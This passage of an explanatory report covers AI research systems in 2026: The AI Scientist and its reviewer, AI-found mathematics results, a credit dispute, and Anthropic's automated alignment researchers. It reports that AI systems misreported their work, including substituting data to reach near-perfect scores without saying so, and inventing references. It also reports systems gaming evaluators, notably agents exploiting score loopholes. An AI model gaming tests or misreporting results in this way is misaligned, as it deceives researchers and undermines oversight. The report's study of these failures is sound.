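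The template-based version of The AI Scientist costs roughly $10 to $15 per paper in computing fees. Beel's team paid only $6 per paper, though each one also took about three and a half hours of human work after installation. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a later system that improves an existing paper through five rounds of AI review and new experiments for about $65. These prices are per draft, and the workshop test took 37 drafts to get one paper over the threshold.

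### How good is the automated reviewer?

The Automated Reviewer has a language model write five separate reviews and then combine them into a decision. Lu's team compared its decisions with the real ones at ICLR using balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of ICLR's accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the percentage of ICLR's rejected papers that it also rejects. Random guessing scores about 50 percent.

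The reviewer scored 69 percent on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which may have been in the model's training data, and 66 percent on papers from 2025, which could not have been. Human reviewers also scored 66 percent in a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same papers.

| | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
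|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The human committee and the AI reviewer have equal scores but make opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the AI would accept about half of those that the conference rejected. A reviewer this lenient can still rank drafts usefully, but it would be bad at deciding which papers to accept.

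An earlier version had a different bias. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reported 65 percent balanced accuracy for a reviewer based on GPT-4o. When Beel and colleagues gave that reviewer ten human-written papers, it rejected nine, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

Lu and colleagues also found that the Automated Reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system had newer models or more computing power. The papers plausibly did improve, but the reviewer is also an AI model, so the higher scores may partly reflect papers that became more convincing to a model.

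### What outside tests found

Beel's team tested the template-based version on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Five of the 12 planned experiments never ran because of coding errors. The system labelled all 12 ideas as novel, although several were well known, including the two that the researchers had supplied. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one experiment meant to compare four settings used the same one throughout.

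The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed the most serious errors. Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline, yet found it remarkable for the price. Their test used a 2024 model and one small data set, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Luo's team tested the tree-search version with a task they had invented, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The system had to work out hidden rules about sequences of coloured shapes. They found three problems:

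- It preferred easy tests. The researchers offered 20 data sets without revealing how hard they were. When the system could see the best previous scores, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest fifth. Without those scores, the figure was 18 percent.
- It replaced the data. The researchers secretly made 20 or 30 percent of the test answers wrong, so an honest method should score no more than about 80 or 70 percent. In five of 20 runs, the system used only part of the data or made up its own, and four of those runs reported scores of 97 percent or more. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change.
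- It chose winners by their test scores. Researchers should pick a method first and use the final test only once, because otherwise a lucky score looks like a good method. When Luo's team gave the worst of five candidates the best test score, the system picked it 49 percent of the time. It had never picked that candidate before the swap.

The system did not train on the test answers, and there was no sign that it deliberately chose flattering measures. But readers would struggle to notice the problems that did occur from the paper alone. An AI auditor that saw only the papers was right 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. When it also had the code and logs, it was right 74 percent of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require code and logs.

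Newer systems have similar faults. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports that 9 percent of the references from one system and 21 percent from another did not appear to exist. Systems that drew their references from a structured search had no such references, so this problem looks fixable. A mismatch between paper and code is harder to catch. In one case the reported score was within 3 percent of the real one, but the paper described a completely different algorithm from the code's.

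Automatic audits can catch some reporting errors. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes one that compares a report's numbers, settings and citations with the underlying files. A report can pass such an audit even if the experiment was badly designed, because the audit only checks that the report describes the experiment accurately.

### Autonomy that is shown and autonomy that is asserted

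In their verification survey, Ding and colleagues count a closed loop as shown if released code proves that results feed into the next experiment, and as claimed if the developers only say that they do.

Both versions of The AI Scientist have demonstrated closed loops, although the system's own scores drive them, as in most of the closed loops in the survey. This is more than many developers offer. Of the 24 systems in the survey, 20 released their code, but only nine released the records or random starting values needed to reproduce a run. Only nine reported any method for checking that their ideas were new. The AI Scientist's openness is one reason outsiders have found so many faults in it, and a less open system with no known faults may simply have had less scrutiny.

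### The case against autonomous discovery

In May 2026, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that bigger models and better scaffolds will not make AI agents autonomous scientists, because the problem lies in how developers train and use them. They accept that the agents are useful collaborators. Their argument covers the natural sciences but exempts mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, so the mathematical discoveries that AI made later in 2026 do not refute it.

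Their first objection is that AI draws research towards whatever is easy to measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, the habit of treating what can't be counted as unimportant. An agent can search for a battery material that conducts ions well, for example, but people must decide whether conductivity, cost or ease of manufacture is the real obstacle. As evidence, they cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 percent.

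That analysis covers people who use AI tools, and they may differ from other scientists in many ways, so it is only indirect evidence about autonomous agents. But later events mostly fit the argument. OpenAI's research intern works on tasks that people set, and Discovery Loop began with machine learning, where results are easy to score. The rebuilt Eve is a partial exception because it chooses its own questions about yeast.

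The next objection is that models lack information that more published papers would not supply. Papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge scientists pick up at the bench, such as which published recipes do not work as written. Bisht's team cites a 2016 study in which a model trained on failed chemical reactions predicted successful conditions better than experienced chemists did.

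Results from the autumn weaken this objection somewhat. GPT-6 Astra clearly beat an earlier model on OpenAI's test of everyday laboratory work, so models are getting better at practical tasks. The hints in LabBench also seemed to help agents use knowledge they already had, though someone who knows what to look for has to provide those hints.

The argument about diversity has the most original evidence. Bisht's team thinks that training models to give answers people prefer pushes the models towards familiar ideas. To test for this, it gave 12 models from four developers about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. Ideas from different companies' models were nearly as similar to each other as ideas from one model asked repeatedly. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models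 amounted to 3.6.

In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune predicts whole scientific communities of AI agents that build on one another's discoveries. Such a community would lose much of the benefit of having many members if they thought alike, and the AI Scientist's developers report that it often produces very similar ideas in different runs.

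But the experiment compared models only with one another, so it does not show whether ten scientists reading the same paper would have proposed more varied ideas. It also does not show that preference training caused the similarity, since all the models had been trained on much of the same literature. Similar ideas are not always bad. One idea from The AI Scientist closely resembled work that a human team later published in a physics journal, although the human team carried out the idea better.

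Some of The AI Scientist's developers are more hopeful about machine creativity in general. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised researchers, and argues that AI can create new knowledge when it learns by trial and error rather than only imitating people. One example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It rediscovered opening patterns that people had refined over centuries, then abandoned some of them for better ones.

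Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so, like mathematics, it is one of the easier cases. For science, Dharna and colleagues say AI needs well-defined goals, strict checking and human judgment. Their examples are evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat the consensus, but the conditions they set fit AI-assisted research better than full automation.

The last objection is that most benchmarks test whether an agent can find a single correct answer, while real research requires changing course when the evidence contradicts a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of cases and revised a refuted belief in only 26 percent. They add that current agents cannot use physical results to correct the models behind their predictions.

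Tests from later in 2026 come closer to real research and confirm that the easier ones overstated what AI systems could do. In AI Scientists' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 did far worse on real equipment than in simulation. But the claim about physical results now looks too strong, because Google Research's agents corrected their design rules after control experiments exposed a false discovery.

The study of agent runs also undermines part of the case it is meant to support. The underlying model's reasoning ability explained far more of the difference in success than the scaffold did, which suggests that better models would help agents more than better scaffolds would. Better models may help least with research ideas. *AppliedScientist* reports that, in three language-processing papers, the system fixed 17 of 21 weaknesses in how the research had been done, but only one of five in the ideas.

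Some of the remedies Bisht's team proposes would be useful even if parts of their argument are wrong. One is a public register where AI systems must record each hypothesis before testing it. A person might find this tedious, but an agent could do it automatically. The register would show how many attempts each success took and preserve the failures that papers leave out.

### The five steps in the workshop test

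People set the theme, and for the pest paper they also steered the system towards practical subjects and selected the data. Within those limits, The AI Scientist chose the specific questions, formed the hypotheses, ran the tests and interpreted the results. People decided which papers to submit, and human reviewers judged them. The researchers took responsibility by obtaining permission, looking for errors and withdrawing the paper.

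Both versions fit level 3 on King's scale better than level 4. In the template-based version, people set the topic and the starting code. The tree-search version comes closer to level 4 because it frames its own smaller questions and reports its conclusions, but level 4 describes a research programme, and each run produces one short paper without building on the previous one. The workshop test also needed more human selection than level 3 implies.

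## Mathematics and algorithms: discoveries a computer can check

The AI Scientist ran its own experiments, but its automated reviewer could not reliably identify which of its papers were sound. Computers can check results in mathematics and algorithm design more reliably. A computer can run a program on test cases, confirm that the answers are right and measure how long the program takes. It can also check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language. Neither check needs the cells and laboratory staff that limit how many of Co-Scientist's ideas people can test.

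Automation has gone furthest in mathematics and algorithms mainly because a computer can check the results. If only one in 10,000 of an agent's guesses is right, a person who spends an hour on each would need about five working years to check 10,000 of them, while a computer that takes a second for each would need less than three hours. With automatic checking, the agent can work unsupervised and learn from its failures, and people only have to look at the guesses that pass.

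### What a formal check covers

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A proof that Lean has accepted is therefore as trustworthy from an unreliable model as from a famous mathematician.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. An agent that wrote "odd numbers" instead of "prime numbers" could prove its version in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes comparing the formal statement with the intended one as the crucial check people must still do. This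 comparison takes much less work than reading a whole proof.

Formal proofs used to take too long to write for this to matter much. Thomas Hales and his colleagues spent more than a decade on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and finished in 2014. AI models can now translate a long proof into Lean in a day or less.

### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

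Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, relies on scores instead of formal proofs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores the first. Gemini models propose changes based on earlier versions and their scores. The evaluator runs each new version, and AlphaEvolve stores the best ones, along with some that work differently, to build on in the next round.

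For example, suppose a data centre receives six computing jobs that need 3, 3, 7, 6, 7 and 4 units of memory, in that order. Each machine has 10 units, and the goal is to use as few machines as possible.

| Version | Rule | Machines used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put each job on the newest machine, and start another if it does not fit | 5 | Starting point |
| 2 | Try every machine already in use before starting another | 4 | Kept |
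| 3 | Like version 2, but skip any job above 6 units | 2 | Rejected, because two jobs never ran |
| 4 | Like version 2, but place the largest jobs first | 3 | Kept |

The jobs need 30 units in total, so no program could use fewer than three machines. In most real problems, nobody knows the best possible score, and the search continues until the improvements stop or the money runs out.

An evaluator that only counted machines would have picked version 3. This problem occurs in practice, because the computer's check depends on how well a person wrote it. When a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, the system was good at finding loopholes, such as an evaluator that accepted approximate answers too easily.

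Google uses a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for a much harder version of this problem, and says the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices (grids of numbers). Google's engineers checked that the circuit still worked and added the change to a forthcoming AI chip. Even small percentages save a lot of money for a company that spends many billions of dollars on computing.

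AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is also about matrices. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications with the method students learn, and 49 with one Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can confirm that it works by multiplying out the formulas. Google DeepMind also gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

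All of these are constructions, meaning examples that a computer can inspect. AlphaEvolve, for example, showed that 593 equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Showing that 594 is impossible, or that a statement holds for infinitely many numbers, requires a proof rather than a score. In 2026, general language models began to produce proofs that experts had failed to find for decades.

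### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

A grid contains more pairs of points at some longer distances. In a grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 but eight at distance √5, because there are eight ways to go two steps in one direction and one step sideways. At distance √65 it has 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the grid is shrunk until that distance is one unit, about 8*n* pairs are one unit apart. Bigger grids allow distances with even more neighbours.

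With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*), where C is a constant. Log log *n* increases without limit, though extremely slowly, so C/log log *n* shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could produce substantially more pairs, and most mathematicians believed him.

An internal OpenAI model proved him wrong, as OpenAI (2026) announced in May. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is above zero and does not shrink as *n* grows. The proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton University showed that 0.014 works. The true maximum is still unknown, and the best upper limit, from 1984, is roughly *n*^(4/3).

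The difference would not be visible in a drawing. If C were 1, the old grid's extra exponent would fall below 0.014 only when *n* had more than 10^30 digits. But the conjecture was about *n* growing without limit, and in that case it is false.

The proof starts from the same idea as Erdős's grid. Each grid point corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1, and how many neighbours a point has at a given distance depends on how such numbers split into factors. The model replaced these numbers with ones from more complicated systems that have more symmetries, and used tools from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew those tools well but had not expected them to matter for points on a plane.

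Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, says that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" but executed like an amazing mathematician. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes both him and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University, who thinks that the belief that the conjecture was true probably limited human progress. People who believe a statement tend to look for a proof, but the solution was a counterexample.

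Most of the human work came after the discovery. OpenAI's staff had given a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős's problems as a test, without aiming it at this one or building a scaffold for it. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof themselves and wrote a companion paper that explains it and puts it in context. One of them, Thomas Bloom, answers "a moderated yes" when asked whether the proof has improved the understanding of geometry, because it suggests that number theory has more to offer geometry than anyone suspected.

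Bloom also maintains an online catalogue of about 1,000 Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, people, AI or the two together solved roughly 50 of them in early 2026, and several of the solutions were no harder than a challenging homework exercise. By contrast, experts had worked on the unit-distance problem for nearly 80 years.

OpenAI followed it with solutions to ten more problems or groups of problems, none of which had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI estimates that the output needed to find them would cost customers about $2,000. Staff wrote the papers with the help of the same model, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness but credits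 the arguments to its system.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids. Engineers and forecasters use them to study aircraft, weather and blood flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always keep moving smoothly, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. Viscosity, the friction that makes honey flow slowly, works against a blowup by smoothing out motion.

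In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. To solve it, someone must prove one of four statements in the official description. In A and B, no outside force acts on the fluid and its motion always stays smooth, either in endless space (A) or in a space that repeats at regular intervals in every direction (B). In C and D, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid and its motion can break down, in the same two settings.

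OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that its agents had proved statements C and D of the problem. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex. The vortex spirals inwards, stretching thin and spinning faster and faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is keeping the force smooth, since an infinite force could obviously produce an infinite speed. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity become enormous, so they have to cancel almost exactly to leave a smooth force.

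This solves the prize problem as the institute wrote it, but does not determine whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Scientific American reports that most experts usually leave the force out because they assumed it made no difference. The result has no immediate practical use. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so a singularity is a point where the equations stop describing them.

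OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It gave all the open Millennium problems, and a few other problems, to agents running on a new model that was still in training. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their groups. For Navier–Stokes, staff gave statements A and B to some groups and statements C and D to others.

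The breakthrough came on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that solutions to these equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

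A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and have it checked. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars, more than the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

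The agents could also build on an important idea from Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to produce blowups by adding an outside force. They built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combined them into a flow that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was not smooth, so the method did not meet the prize's requirements. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on their work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls the two men the heroes of the story.

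### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were also trying to complete the programme. They had spent about a year on it with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Both say the project was personal and not Anthropic's. On 15 August they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, and a week later Lean confirmed it. They were still making the proof readable when rumours about them began to spread.

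Buckmaster says that he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to say that he and Alpöge would soon publish results. The mathematician replied the same day, asking for details to avoid competing and offering computing power. Three days later, in calls with OpenAI, Buckmaster learned that its model had a proof for Navier–Stokes. By his account, OpenAI first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement, but he learned during the conversation that a whole team had worked on the problem, that the model had started with easier ones, and that the effort had begun after news of his work reached the company.

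He was most alarmed that OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force. Hardly anyone else was working on it, and he did not think a model would arrive there within days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions.

Buckmaster also objects to how OpenAI proposed to share the credit. Under one proposal, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports his allegation that when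 he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He declined both proposals and published shortly before midnight on 7 September, 12 hours ahead of OpenAI. He apologised for the quality of the rushed papers and called one of them "AI slop".

OpenAI agrees that the rumours prompted its effort, but says it realised only later that they were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says it contacted them after Lean had confirmed the proof, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. According to OpenAI, it offered to publish at the same time and to recognise their priority, and it let them see all its prompts. It also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody looked up their data. Scientific American reports that the company denied all the allegations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that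 the two approaches appear to be different.

The two sides proved different results about the Euler equations. OpenAI's agents needed no outside force, which makes their result harder, since a force of zero also counts as smooth. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove the forced version, but claims credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster had only a Lean check in progress for a somewhat easier variant of Navier–Stokes.

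OpenAI's choice of the forced version is weak evidence that it used private information. Statements C and D are in the official description, so anyone working through all four statements would have tried them, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method. The rumours alone probably helped somewhat, because it is easier to commit 10,000 agents to a problem after hearing that somebody has solved it.

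OpenAI says that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Outsiders cannot check. Buckmaster says that he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone. The case still gives mathematicians a reason to hesitate before putting an unpublished idea into a company's model, since the company may be able to spend millions of dollars to finish the work first.

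### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, uses switches to explain the next problem, which computer scientists call 3-SAT. There is a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. A rule might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can take this form.

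Trying every setting soon becomes impractical, because each added switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and a few hundred have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. Researchers had found faster methods, but the time they took still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest lists of rules with *n* switches.

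To refute it, someone had to find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, such as one that takes 2^√*n* steps. With 100 switches, that method would take 1,024 steps, while trying every setting would take about 10^30.

OpenAI and Anthropic each found such a method on 16 October 2026 and published it ten days later. Both methods are much slower than that example. They are also more general than necessary, because they count all the settings that satisfy the rules instead of only deciding whether one exists. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI's agents used about 9,000 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes.

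OpenAI's model first wrote its argument in ordinary mathematical language, and a Lean version followed the next day. The Lean theorem has a slightly weaker bound than the paper. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the exponent in the paper is at most a constant times *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), while the one in Lean has (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Both grow more slowly than *n*, so either bound is enough to refute ETH. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

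Anthropic also had its proof formalised in Lean. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that AI models wrote the Lean proof, that other copies of the same models reviewed it, and that AI models also compared it with the printed version. Lean checks the logic whichever model wrote the proof, so the headline makes this sound worse than it is. The comparison with the printed theorem is a fair concern, because copies of a model may all misread a definition in the same way.

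The algorithms will not speed up computation in practice. Szeider calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, far more than any computer could store. The refutation matters because hundreds of papers had assumed ETH to show that other problems were hard. Those papers no longer show this, although the problems have not become easy. The more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open, because settling it would take a much faster method.

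People contributed mostly after the discovery. Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the paper's presentation. Hexagon, the site where they posted it, labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to understand its result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. They were unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before the release.

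In an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the three experts invited their colleagues to take part. According to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), they stressed that their involvement did not certify the result, and that others must be able to reconstruct, question and build on it. They plan a version that people can read in full, an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

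OpenAI published this way partly in response to criticism of earlier releases. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that outside experts have to turn into understanding. On the same day, OpenAI announced a result in quantum field theory, the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld the AI's proof on the advice of a group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Until OpenAI publishes that proof, outsiders cannot do the easy check that makes the other results so convincing.

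### Who chose the problems

People posed all three problems between 1946 and 2000. Each had an exact statement and a reputation, so success was easy to recognise and certain to attract attention. Scientific American reports that AI companies search the mathematical literature for open problems that their models might solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions, because a reputation for difficulty may keep experts and students away.

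Companies that choose their own problems can also announce only their successes. First Proof, a test that a group of mathematicians published in February 2026, avoided this. They posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted until a deadline. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six, according to most of the experts who judged its proofs. The experts disagreed about one of the six, which can happen when people judge proofs written in ordinary language.

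Sometimes a system makes more of the choices itself, but a person still sets the problem. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the prime numbers. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. In a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound in the same area, but did not prove the hypothesis. The proof came in November 2026, also with the help of AI.

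People therefore chose the question in every case. The AI formed the hypotheses, which here were programs, constructions and lines of proof, and did nearly all of the testing. AlphaEvolve's evaluators and Lean checked most of the results, and mathematicians checked the unit-distance proof. People also had to decide whether an evaluator or a formal theorem represented the right problem, and the companies and outside experts explained why the results mattered. OpenAI has said that it takes responsibility for the correctness of its ten smaller results, even though Lean had checked them.

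AlphaEvolve, the unit-distance proof and Claude's 3-SAT algorithm fit level 3 on King's scale, because people set the question and the systems worked on it without help. The Navier–Stokes result, the most celebrated, is closer to level 2 because staff repeatedly moved agents between problems and passed ideas from one group to another. On the AutoResearch scale, the Lean-checked proofs come closer to L3 than any of the laboratory cases. People still have to confirm which statement Lean has proved, but they no longer have to check every step of the proof.

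## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and Claude's share of the company's work

Lean can check a proof line by line, but most AI research has no test that exact. Anthropic, whose Claude model found one of the two 3-SAT algorithms, has looked for AI safety problems where a computer can at least score every attempt. In 2026 it published two experiments in which Claude agents worked on such problems. It also published figures on how much of the company's everyday research and engineering Claude does.

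Both experiments concern *alignment*, the work of making AI models behave as people intend. Anthropic has more ideas for alignment research than its staff can test. It also expects that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and nobody yet knows how to do that well.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers can study that problem today by using a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the more capable AI. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment of this kind. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the student was one with four billion. The student learned to pick the better of two chatbot replies from examples the teacher had labelled, often wrongly.

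The score is the share of the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 65 percent has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a score of 0.25. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that falls to 58 percent scores −0.1.

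Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for training methods that would raise this score. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the workspaces, so an agent had to send its student's answers to a separate server to get a score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. The agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next by themselves.

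The agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. With the accuracies in the example above, the agents' student would be right 79.4 percent of the time and the humans' student 64.6 percent.

The two sides did not work under the same conditions. The agents started with working code for the earlier methods and were free to invent new ones. They also worked about seven times as many hours as two people would in a week of eight-hour days. The result is therefore better evidence of how much research the agents can do than of how skilled they are.

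Some of the agents' ideas surprised Wen and colleagues. One method, which scored 0.75, uses the student model's representation of each training example, a list of numbers that is similar for similar examples. If the teacher labels an example differently from the examples most similar to it, the label is probably wrong. The method combines this clue with three others, drops the half of the examples that look least reliable and trains the student on the rest. Wen and colleagues call the idea "alien" but could understand it, and they say checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

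Without the vague starting points, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. Too much guidance also hurt performance. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents without one, because they could not run a small test of a doubtful assumption first.

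### Why a winning score may not transfer

The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The best method scored 0.94 on checking answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on checking computer code, about twice the human result for code. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher on code. This method relied heavily on what the student knew before training, and the student knew much less about code.

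In a more important test, Anthropic used its own training systems to try one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sold to customers. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from random variation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* concludes that the effect vanished in production. That is true of the method Anthropic tried, but it did not test the others in production.

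The method uses the larger model's own preference between the two replies to correct the teacher's labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, by making the model choose A or B in a single word without reasoning first. They also expect the problem to recur, because agents that optimise a score tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

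Luck is another reason to discount a winning score. If 100 methods are equally good and random variation typically moves each measured score by 3 points, the highest score will be about 7.5 points too high on average. Anthropic's agents could submit any number of attempts, and some of them retrained the same method from different random starting values and kept the best result. But luck cannot explain most of the gain, because the best method also did well on mathematics.

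Agents also found ways to score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. The researchers disqualified such entries. They had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

Anthropic concludes that alignment research may soon be limited by a shortage of trustworthy tests rather than of ideas. Agents that can try hundreds of ideas cheaply may not need a good researcher's instinct for which will work. But they do need a score that rises only when the work has improved, and people still have to design that score.

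### Ten alignment failures

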